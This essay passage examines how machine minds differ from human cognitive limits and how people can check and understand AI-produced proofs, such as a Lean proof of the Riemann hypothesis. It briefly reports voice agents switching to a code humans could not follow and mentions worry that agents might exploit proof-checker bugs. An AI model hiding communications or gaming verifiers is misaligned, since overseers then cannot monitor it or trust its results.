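Some skeptics doubt that training alone can solve the problem. In the 2024 book *The Blind Spot*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank, Marcelo Gleiser and Evan Thompson argue that scientific concepts are abstractions from lived experience. The concept of temperature, for example, began with people feeling hot and cold, and only later became a number on a thermometer. On this view, a computer works with the abstractions but lacks the experience they came from, so it is a mistake to equate what it does with human intelligence.

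Frank's argument might be right about meaning or consciousness, but it limits discovery only if some concepts can't be reached without human-like experience, and that is doubtful. Nobody has felt the curvature of spacetime or the spin of an electron. Physicists reached these concepts through mathematics and instruments, which an AI system can also use. The argument is more persuasive as a warning about present systems, which mostly learn from descriptions of the world that use concepts people already have.

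The astrobiologist Sara Walker emphasizes history instead. She regards technologies, including AI, as part of the same evolutionary lineage as the living things that made them. A language model's abilities come from billions of years of evolution and thousands of years of human culture, but so did Einstein's, and he still added something new. This inheritance gives no reason in principle to conclude, as a skeptic might, that a machine can't have ideas of its own.

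## Which limits of the human mind do machines escape?

Machines inherit much of human culture but not the brain that produced it. Psychologists have measured many of that brain's limits, and some seem to come from its materials, size or evolutionary history, which machines don't share. But escaping a limit helps with discovery only if it was holding people back, and a machine without that limit can still think badly.

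### Four things at a time

Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment, such as a phone number they are about to dial. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at roughly seven items. Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2000) that the average is about four, and that individuals range from two to six.

The estimates differ because people group items together. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are hard to remember as twelve letters but easy as FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Cowan calls each group a chunk, meaning a set of items strongly linked to one another and weakly linked to anything else in use. To count chunks, experimenters have to stop people from forming new ones. In some experiments, people repeat a single word while the list appears, so they can't rehearse it. In others, they see more items than they have time to group. Many such methods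 give an average of three to five chunks, though the number is still disputed. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compare Cowan's four units with a rival theory's seven.

Training makes chunks larger but doesn't let people hold more of them in mind. Expert chess players remember about as many chunks as other players, but each chunk is a bigger pattern of pieces. Cowan also expects that a new chunk can join only about four parts, because all the parts have to be in mind at once. If so, experts have to build large patterns in layers, which may be one reason expertise takes years.

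A similar limit applies to variables that affect one another. Suppose a field yields 10 tons with both water and fertilizer, 6 with only water, 5 with only fertilizer and 4 with neither. Fertilizer adds 4 tons to a watered field and 1 ton to a dry one, so the interaction between water and fertilizer is

(10 − 6) − (5 − 4) = 3 tons.

If the interaction between two variables is different on clay and on sand, there is a three-way interaction. If that difference changes with temperature, there is a four-way interaction. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) tested how complex an interaction people can understand. According to the University of Queensland (2005), 30 academics looked at bar graphs of such interactions and completed partial descriptions of them. They were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones,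 and did no better than chance on five-way interactions.

If each variable has two values, a five-way interaction involves 32 averages, which a computer can add and subtract instantly. With 20 variables there are about a million averages, which is still easy for a computer. But any of the academics could also have calculated a five-way interaction with a pencil and the right formula. The experiment measures how much people can grasp at once, which matters most when nobody yet knows which formula to use.

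It is less clear that language models have escaped this limit. A model's context window can hold several books, and the network can draw on any part of them at each step. Yet GPT-5 did poorly on working memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' test. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) argues that adding memory chips to a computer simulating a brain might not enlarge the brain's working memory, because that capacity may depend on how well the brain separates relevant information from irrelevant, rather than on how much it can store.

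### Ten bits per second

People also act on information slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), two neuroscientists estimate the rate at about 10 bits per second, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. They work out how many different outcomes a person could have produced, convert that number to bits and divide by the time taken:

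| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 600 characters, about 1 bit each | 1 minute | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's Cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits, for about 2⁶⁵ arrangements | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits, for about 2²²⁶ orders | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorizing random zeros and ones | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

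Every row except the first comes from champions. English carries so little information per character because readers can usually guess the next letter. Expert typists type far more slowly when the letters are random.

Zheng and Meister also give some higher figures, including 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, so 10 is only a rough order of magnitude. The senses take in far more. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

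The main criticism is about what the figure leaves out. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes an objection by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most of the nervous system. The New York Times (2024) reports that Sauerbrei accepts the limit for conscious tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains that choosing which face of the cube to turn counts toward the 10 bits, but coordinating the fingers does not. Jiang adds that all the measurements rely on what people do with their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside.

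The narrower reading is the one that matters for research, because choosing an experiment or writing a proof is deliberate. A model that writes 75 words a second produces 375 bits per second, counted the same way as the typist's output, and a company can run thousands of copies. But a model can write invalid proofs at that rate too, so it doesn't follow that machines will excel at every human task simply because computing power keeps doubling, as Zheng and Meister predict.

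### Slow neurons and a small skull

A typical neuron in the cortex fires a few times a second and conveys about 2 bits each time, so Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron can transmit as much as the whole person does, about 10 bits a second. The slowness of neurons therefore doesn't explain the limit. The bottleneck seems to be that people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another.

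Zheng and Meister suggest that people can't think in parallel because brains first evolved to steer a body, which can only be in one place at a time, and abstract thought inherited this design. The idea is speculative, and in Scientific American Meister calls the inability to think in parallel "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about". But if the limit comes from steering a body, machines need not share it, and OpenAI's 10,000 agents pursued many approaches to Navier-Stokes at once.

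Slow nerve signals limit how large a brain can be and still think quickly. The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at around 100 meters per second, so a signal takes at least 2 milliseconds to cross 20 centimeters of brain. In that time, light in an optical fiber travels about 400 kilometers. A machine could therefore fill many buildings and still exchange signals between its most distant parts as quickly as a brain does. The human brain also has to fit inside a skull small enough to pass through the birth canal, a limit machines don't have.

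Brains can evolve to be larger and still stay fast. Jiang notes that brain volume varies several thousandfold among mammals while the brain's rhythms stay much the same, perhaps because a few thick, fast fibers compensate for the longer distances. Size also isn't all that matters for intelligence. The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Sotala cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that evolution can change brain size quickly, so if only size mattered, people would probably have evolved from chimpanzee-like ancestors in much less time.

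### How long would it take to read 100,000 papers?

Slow reading handicaps researchers. Suppose a field has 100,000 papers of 6,000 words each, or 600 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them all would take one person 2.4 million minutes, which is 40,000 hours or about 20 working years. At the 238 words a minute that Xie and Alanwar give for nonfiction, it would take about a year longer. By then, researchers would have published many more papers in the field.

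A machine's speed depends on its size and hardware, but one can estimate it:

1. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per token for each number in the network that it uses. If it uses 100 billion numbers, that is 2 × 10¹¹ operations.
2. An AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second can therefore process 2,000 tokens a second, or about 1,500 words. This is 360 times as fast as the human reader.
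3. One chip would finish the 600 million words in about 111 hours, and 1,000 chips would finish in under 7 minutes.

A model could process every word of these papers without understanding the field. A context window of a million tokens holds about 125 of them, so the model would have to process them in 800 batches. There are about 5 billion possible pairs of papers, and only one pair in 800 would be in the window together. The model would find a connection between papers in different batches only if its notes, or what it retained from training, preserved the right details. Don Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was this kind of connection. The model could search for promising pairs and reread them, but it would need good judgment about what to look for.

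Speed helps most when the reader can describe the target or recognize something odd on sight. Anthropic's agents found the repeats in viral DNA this way.

### Why do researchers start so late?

People have to learn what others know before they can add to it, and the amount keeps growing. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009), he argues that inventors respond by studying longer and specializing more narrowly, which makes each of them less capable alone and more dependent on a team. He combined the ages of 55,000 inventors with patent records. Across a wide range of technologies, inventors had over time become older at their first invention, more specialized and more likely to work in large teams.

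An earlier paper, *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2005), found that innovators at the end of the twentieth century began producing major ideas 8 years later than those at its start, and did not make up for the delay by producing more after early middle age. Someone who starts at 31 instead of 23 and stops at 60 has 29 productive years instead of 37, a loss of more than a fifth.

Other causes could contribute to these trends. For example, universities may demand more credentials than the work requires, and expensive equipment encourages large teams. But the burden of knowledge explains all three trends, which counts in its favor.

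Machines largely avoid the burden of years of study, because developers train a model once and then copy it. If 10,000 people each study for 20 years, they spend 200,000 years in total, and the next generation has to start again. A model also doesn't have to choose a specialty. When Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis took him outside his own field, Claude could continue because it had learned much of number theory along with many other subjects.

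### A limited supply of talent

Few people are exceptionally good at research, and many of them are already researchers. Suppose ten researchers make 10 discoveries each per decade, and ten less gifted people join them and make 6 each. Total discoveries per decade rise from 100 to 160, but the average per researcher falls from 10 to 8, even though discoveries have become no harder to make.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, use data on earnings in different sectors to estimate researchers' abilities, and conclude that the average has fallen substantially as research has expanded. If they are right, part of the long decline in research productivity would end once research stopped absorbing a growing share of workers. The rest may reflect ideas getting harder to find. Earnings are an imperfect guide to scientific ability, though, because pay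 also depends on what employers can sell.

The 10,000th copy of a machine is as able as the first, but it also has the same blind spots. Many attempts help much less when the copies all tend toward the same wrong approach. A thousand mathematicians of varied ability may therefore try more approaches than a thousand copies of the best one, unless developers find a way to make the copies differ.

### Copying what someone knows

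People can't copy knowledge directly. Xie and Alanwar point out that two brains share no memory, so everything has to leave one through speech or movement and enter the other through the senses. Much gets lost on the way. They cite a study that found a group of 100 people had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for a common noun such as "penguin", and that each person assumed the others shared their own.

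Skills are even harder to pass on. Jiang explains why copying the pattern of activity in a pianist's brain into someone else's wouldn't make that person a pianist. The pattern would have to suit the recipient's own hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting errors. This is partly true of robots too. A company can copy a skill to an identical robot, but one with longer arms or weaker motors would need more practice.

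Software can be copied exactly, but combining what different copies have learned is harder. If two copies of a model train on different subjects, averaging the numbers in their networks may or may not produce a model with the knowledge of both. The copies can still exchange written notes, as people do, and read them much faster than people can.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better, perhaps in the way that people think better than chimpanzees.

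Most of the machine advantages described so far belong to the first two forms:

| Human limit | Machine advantage | Form | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reading and writing | Faster processing | Speed | Mostly hardware |
| One train of thought | Many copies at once | Collective | Hardware, and a good way to divide the work |
| Long training and scarce talent | Exact copies of a trained model | Collective | Hardware, after one successful training run |
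| About four chunks or variables | Larger and more detailed mental models | Quality | Hardware and better thinking |
| Poor judgment of what matters | None that is reliable yet | Quality | Better thinking, and feedback to learn it from |

Sotala's analysis of expertise helps explain why better thinking is harder to achieve. Experts rarely compare every option. They recognize a situation and so know what matters and what to do. When a situation is unfamiliar, they simulate it mentally. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, these simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. One professor, for example, used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. But he expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he had not allowed for the government's reluctance to close failing factories.

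A computer model can contain tens of thousands of variables, so a machine could easily include that one, but someone or something would still have to realize that it mattered. Sotala's own evidence suggests that good forecasts don't come mainly from adding variables. In a large forecasting contest, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Some of the best participants spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others did.

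Expertise also requires feedback. Sotala cites research in which weather forecasters and chess masters developed real expertise but stockbrokers and court judges did not, largely because stockbrokers and judges seldom learn quickly and clearly whether they were right. A machine that practiced judging court cases a thousand times as fast as a person would mostly repeat its mistakes if it didn't learn which of its verdicts were correct.

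In 2016, Sotala expected that combining theorem provers with learned intuition might eventually produce superhuman ability in mathematics, where feedback is excellent. The past year's proofs support this, but they don't show which of Bostrom's forms was responsible. OpenAI's search for the Navier-Stokes proof used speed and numbers on a huge scale, while Claude's chain of theta lifts looks more like quality. Bostrom argued that any of the forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. For example, a fast enough team of ordinary minds could have time to design a better mind.

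### What do people still do better?

People seem to learn from much less data than large language models do. By age 20 a person has heard or read between 30 million and 400 million words, according to Xie and Alanwar, and a large language model trains on 1,000 to 100,000 times as many.

The comparison leaves out everything else a child takes in. Xie and Alanwar also cite Yann LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, which is fifty times the text in the largest training sets. Zheng and Meister would reply that people use hardly any of it. At 10 bits per second, a person who learned nonstop for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes, and the human genome could add at most 0.8 gigabytes of inherited information. If they are right, the brain learns very efficiently. But their calculation assumes that people take in almost nothing without deliberate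 attention, which they support with a few examples but can't prove.

Machines are at a disadvantage mainly in training. Once trained, a model can often work out a new rule from a few examples, as GPT-6 Astra did in the small games of ARC-AGI-3. But a discovery may depend on a new skill for which few examples exist, such as interpreting scans of a disease with thirty known patients. A human specialist may still learn more from each case than a model does.

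The human brain also uses little power, about 20 watts compared with roughly 1,000 for a single AI chip. The chip can still use less energy for a given job because it finishes much faster. Reading the 100,000 papers would take one chip about 110 kilowatt-hours and a human brain about 800. Training a leading model, however, takes many thousands of times the roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours a brain uses in its first 20 years, though one training run serves all the model's copies.

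### Don't tools already extend human minds?

Many of these limits apply only to a person working alone and without tools. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words, can match one large group of objects with another perfectly while both are in view, but make mistakes when they have to remember the quantity. Xie and Alanwar conclude that number words are a technology for storing quantities. Mathematical notation goes much further by giving long ideas short names. In Lean's library, a definition's fully expanded length grows exponentially with the number of layers beneath it, while its written length stays about the same. A mathematician can therefore use an enormous structure as a single chunk.

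Institutions also extend what human minds can do. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors, none of whom could have done the work alone. By Bostrom's standard, modern science is already a powerful collective intelligence. But its members still have to communicate, and a team of 100 has 4,950 possible pairs. A group of 100 AI agents has just as many, but each exchange can be much faster. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration in which two voice agents recognized each other as AI and switched from English to a code that human listeners could not follow.

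People can also benefit from AI's advantages by using it as a tool, as Alpöge did. But someone has to take in the results, and brain implants may not make this much faster. Zheng and Meister predict that a person with an implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, while Jiang expects real gains at first that shrink as the number of electrodes grows. For now, a person who received a 500-word report from each of 1,000 agents every day would need 33 hours a day to read them.

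## Are some truths beyond human understanding, and can people still check them?

Some philosophers think there may be truths that a human mind could not grasp however long it had. That would be a stricter limit than a lack of time, such as that of someone who would need 33 hours a day to read their agents' reports. If such truths exist, machines might find answers that nobody could understand, and people would have to decide whether to rely on them.

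### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. Another kind of mind might understand theories that are closed to people, just as people can grasp things that monkeys can't, and monkeys can grasp things that rats can't.

McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains it, but argued that people cannot discover that property. People can observe their experiences through introspection, but when they examine a brain they find only shapes and electrical activity. Theories that explain those physical observations only introduce more physical properties. He concluded that people cannot form the concept that would connect the brain to experience.

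The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond their abilities. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but not one where they must turn right at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky thinks people must have similar limits because they also evolved. The inborn structure that lets a child learn a language from few examples would make other things hard or impossible to learn, just as an inductive bias that helps a system learn from photographs may not help it learn anything else.

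This makes it plausible that human understanding has limits, but it doesn't help much in locating them. Evolution did not prepare people for quantum theory either, and physicists learned it anyway. The philosopher Daniel Dennett noted that a monkey can't even understand a question about electrons, whereas people do understand the questions whose answers are supposedly beyond them. That is encouraging but not decisive, because a question can be far easier to understand than its answer. A ten-year-old, for example, can understand Fermat's Last Theorem but not its proof.

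### Are people universal explainers?

Deutsch, the physicist who stated the physical Church-Turing thesis, rejects cognitive closure entirely. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that any mind can understand. Machines could then surpass people only in speed and memory, and people could make up the difference with technology. Part of his argument is about computation:

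1. Any mind's thinking is a physical process, so a universal computer could carry it out.
2. People can carry out any computation too, given enough time and paper.
3. So people can carry out whatever thinking leads another mind to understand a theory.
4. Therefore people can understand the theory.

The last step doesn't follow, because a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person carries out a computation that produces fluent Chinese without learning a word of the language. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system.

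The argument would also apply to creatures that nobody regards as universal explainers. In 1996 the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin described a universal Turing machine with only 22 rules. Suppose someone trained a pigeon to follow those rules by pecking at colored lights. With enough time and storage, the pigeon could carry out any computation, including a simulation of a number theorist, but it would not understand number theory.

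Deutsch's better reason for his view is that people create explanations by guessing and then criticizing their guesses, and he thinks a mind able to do this at all can do it for any subject. He compares this with number systems. Tally marks soon become unmanageable, but ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number, so a small change can produce complete generality. The comparison shows that such a jump is possible. Mathematicians can prove that ten digits are enough for every whole number, but nobody has a comparable proof about explanations, or even a definition of "explanation" precise enough to allow one.

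The history of science partly supports Deutsch. People have come to understand curved spacetime, infinite sets and other things far removed from their ancestors' lives. But this record is biased, because people couldn't record a failure to understand something they couldn't conceive of.

### What tools and cooperation add

In *The End of Science?* (2020), Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis argue that pessimists confuse several kinds of limit. One is a lack of *representational access*, when we can't develop an accurate theory of something. Another is a lack of *imaginative understanding*, when we have an accurate theory but no intuitive feel for it. For example, nobody can picture a ten-dimensional cube, but anyone who knows Pythagoras's theorem can calculate that if its sides have length 1, its opposite corners are √10 ≈ 3.16 apart.

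Boudry and colleagues also distinguish hard limits, which nothing could overcome, from soft ones, which only make progress difficult. They separate what the brain can do alone from what it can do with writing, mathematics, instruments and other people. They argue that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should show that no combination of these aids would help, since the aids can be combined in endless ways.

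That is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who would have to rule out aids that nobody has invented yet. But if he failed to meet it, that would not prove that every truth is within reach. It is also unclear what counts as human access when one of the aids is a machine that does most of the thinking. A person who learns from Claude that the Riemann hypothesis is true may gain no more insight than someone who looks up the answer in the back of a textbook.

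### What if an explanation takes longer than a lifetime?

Even if Deutsch is right that people lack only speed and memory, some explanations might take 500 years to absorb. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) asks what would count as understanding a result whose proof nobody could read in a lifetime. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer compare advanced AI to visiting aliens and suggest that it might take generations to learn what the aliens know.

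A group can sometimes divide the work of understanding an explanation. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about 15,000 pages by roughly a hundred authors, and specialists understand different parts of it. But this only works if someone can explain each part's contribution briefly enough for the others to use it. If an explanation can't be divided that way, limited memory puts it out of people's reach as effectively as cognitive closure would. Deutsch could reply that people might one day enlarge their memories or live for centuries. Even if they do, that doesn't help anyone who has to judge a machine's results today.

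Some true statements can be proved only with proofs too long for any computer to write out. Gödel's method makes it possible to write an arithmetical statement that means, in effect, "This statement has no proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If it had a shorter proof, it would be false, and a system that proves only truths could not prove it. So it has no shorter proof, and it is true. The system can prove it by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof, but that proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

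But the last few sentences explained why the statement is true. They assume that the system proves only truths, which the system itself can't prove. Stronger assumptions can therefore shorten a proof enormously, so the length of the first proof someone finds may be a poor guide to how hard the result is to understand.

### How long is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

Claude's 17 million lines of Lean looked like more than any human could absorb, but Alpöge had made no effort to keep the proof short and said, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". He first said that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke, and it puts the true length at about 60,000 pages.

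He was right about that. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes how Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines. They released a version on November 25, five days after the original, and its compact edition has only about 76,000 lines, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*. Other mathematicians directed AI systems to write accounts in ordinary mathematical language. Suppose a reader spends a minute on each line of Lean and an hour on each page, for 2,000 hours a year:

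| Version | Length | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 17 million lines | 142 years |
| Rewritten Lean proof | About 300,000 lines | 2.5 years |
| Compact edition | About 76,000 lines | 8 months |
| Michael Rubinstein's exposition | 265 pages | 7 weeks |
| Jimmie Adriazola's account | 73 pages | 2 weeks |
| Rubinstein's outline of the rewritten proof | 45 pages | 1 week |

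These reading times are rough estimates, since the compact edition may pack more into each line, and reading a proof isn't the same as understanding it. The shortest versions also leave things out, and Adriazola's account, for instance, lists the steps it assumes without proof. Still, within about ten days there was a version of the proof that a specialist could read in a year, while the original would have taken more than three careers.

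According to McBurnett, Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts and takes any real difficulty as a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If so, the remaining length may shrink further. One example can't show that every machine discovery can be shortened this way, but it suggests waiting before calling a result incomprehensible, because the first version of a machine's proof may be long only because nobody asked for a short one.

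### Checking what one cannot see

People can sometimes confirm a fact they can't perceive. For example, a man who can't tell red from green might hold two balls that look identical to him, while a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks his friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend would be right half the time, and the chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers in a row, the man can be confident that the balls differ in a way that his friend can see and he can't.

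Computer scientists have generalized this idea. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who has a formal proof can convince another person that it exists without revealing anything about how it works. The other person can therefore check that a statement has been proved without learning anything about why it is true.

Lean is a computer program that checks proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. As long as the checker works properly, the reputation and honesty of whoever found the proof no longer matter.

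The checker itself might be faulty, however. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people soon found several in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on every proof. Breitner has not seen an agent exploit such a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, but the possibility worried him enough that he built one of the two formally verified checkers that later accepted the Riemann proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran the checks on an exported copy that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

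With so many independent checks, an undetected error in the logic is now one of the least likely ways to be wrong.

### Does the formal statement mean what people think?

No proof checker can confirm that a formal statement expresses what mathematicians had in mind. Kevin Buzzard gives a simple example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is that when *n* is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. A two-line version in Lean can look right but be false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

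To check the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a person has to read only about 20 lines, which also cover the generalized version. Even so, experts once nearly got them wrong. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the work of David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who had to define the zeta function in Lean even though it has no value at *s* = 1. Every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so their definition assigns an arbitrary one at that point. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis did not exclude the point, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. It turned out to be about −0.977, as Artificial Wasteland explains, so the omission was harmless.

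Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous than mistakes that make it false, which people usually notice because nobody can prove the statement. Suppose we want to prove that every object of some kind appears on a certain list, but a careless definition lets everything onto the list. The proof would pass every check without establishing the result we wanted.

The risk grows with the number of definitions a statement needs. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, currently relies on more than 10,000 lines of code that aren't in Lean's main library. The company Axiom's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, mostly written by AI, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's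 proof of it. This is reasonable, since an error in one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false, but the proof gives less protection against definitions that include too much.

People can also misjudge what a proof covers. OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of its October papers, but the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think the code proved the paper's main result.

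### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

Some philosophers and mathematicians think that even a perfect check leaves out something essential. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs can justify mathematical beliefs because people can understand them and share them. Anyone can, in principle, go through such a proof and see for themselves that the result is true. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of formal proofs should lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

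Terence Tao reached a similar conclusion before the Riemann proof appeared. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) proposes that authors publish a result only if they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human could explain it, even if a computer had verified it. Brian Conrad of Stanford told the *New York Times* that it was "completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand.

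Calegari, writing as Persiflage, disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. Until recently a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but that is no longer true. He compares Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing a proof in an enormous library, so that other people can now try to read it. He later agreed that this wording gives Alpöge too little credit.

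People can also run a proof checker themselves instead of taking someone's word. Dozens of people have compiled the Riemann proof, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can do the same. They have to trust the computer and the checking programs, but these fail less often than the attention and memory a mathematician relies on when reading a 200-page paper. Duede himself defended a version of this reply in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), where he and Kevin Davey argue that people can gain mathematical knowledge from an opaque machine if a proof checker confirms its output, even when the proof is too long for anyone to survey. One can hold both views by distinguishing knowing *that* a theorem is true from understanding *why*.

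In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) adds that people already accept programs they don't understand. Nobody can explain how a neural network chooses its chess moves by reading its numbers, yet everyone agrees that it plays well.

*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) denies that formal correctness is enough to give a proof epistemic value, meaning value as a source of knowledge or understanding. That seems too strong, because people can use a theorem without knowing why it holds. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast way to test whether a number is prime, but its reliability depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that, if the hypothesis is true, any composite number *n* fails a short calculation for at least one whole number below 2(ln *n*)². For a 100-digit number this limit is about 106,000,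 so a computer can try them all. Since November 2026, passing every one of these calculations proves that a number is prime. (Other methods could already prove this without the hypothesis.)

### Digesting proofs

Mathematicians still want more than a list of true statements. Avigad (2026) writes in *Mathematical Understanding* that they ultimately look to mathematics for understanding. The proofs of 2026 gave them little understanding at first. Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians had a similar complaint about OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, according to Brumfiel (2026) in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*.

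Tao divides the solution of a problem into five stages. Someone finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and the result becomes part of the standard theory, with the "right proof" replacing the first one. AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the others, so Tao expects verified proofs to pile up faster than anyone can absorb them. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and reorganizing what others have found.

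He considers the last stage the most valuable, partly because many applications become possible only once mathematicians have fully digested a theory. AI systems also depend on this stage, since they learned from theories that people had spent centuries tidying up.

But machines can sometimes build on a proof before people have fully understood it. Within ten days of Alpöge's announcement, Axiom extended his method to whole families of number systems, although the extension relies on three published theorems that nobody has yet checked in Lean as part of the work. AI also helped people examine Masullo's human-written draft. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument relies on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

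### Can machines explain what they find?

M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. The essay replies that it does not assume this, and that mathematicians should wait for the explanation before they accept the result.

Tao finds that current AI systems often explain trivial steps at length and the most original ones too briefly. He also worries that polished AI text may make every step look equally easy. When human authors struggle with part of an argument, they tend to leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down.

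The best experimental evidence that people can learn a machine's ideas comes from a chess experiment in which Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters. They identified candidate concepts by looking for directions in the network's internal activity that separated AlphaZero's chosen lines of play from inferior ones. They then trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept and discarded the concepts that did not improve its play.

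The four grandmasters took one test before studying AlphaZero's moves and another afterward, and their scores rose by about 6 to 42 percentage points. But each test had only about a dozen positions, so the smallest gain was one extra correct answer. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. No comparison group of grandmasters practiced without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

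The experiment therefore suggests that people can learn some superhuman concepts, but it is weak evidence about how many, because Schut and colleagues deliberately selected concepts that were easy to teach, and chess positions are easy to show. The grandmasters learned to find better moves without anyone putting the concepts into words, and they may not have needed to know why those moves work.

### A theorem about explaining AI

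*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that when an AI system performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both simple enough for people to understand and completely faithful. A completely faithful explanation would let someone calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as desired.

They measure simplicity by length, because people can't understand an explanation that is too long to read. If *X* is a question, *Y* is a correct answer, *q* is the probability the system gives to that answer and *L* is the length of the explanation in bits, the theorem is roughly

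E[−log₂ *q*(*Y*|*X*)] + *L* ≥ E[*C*(*Y*|*X*)],

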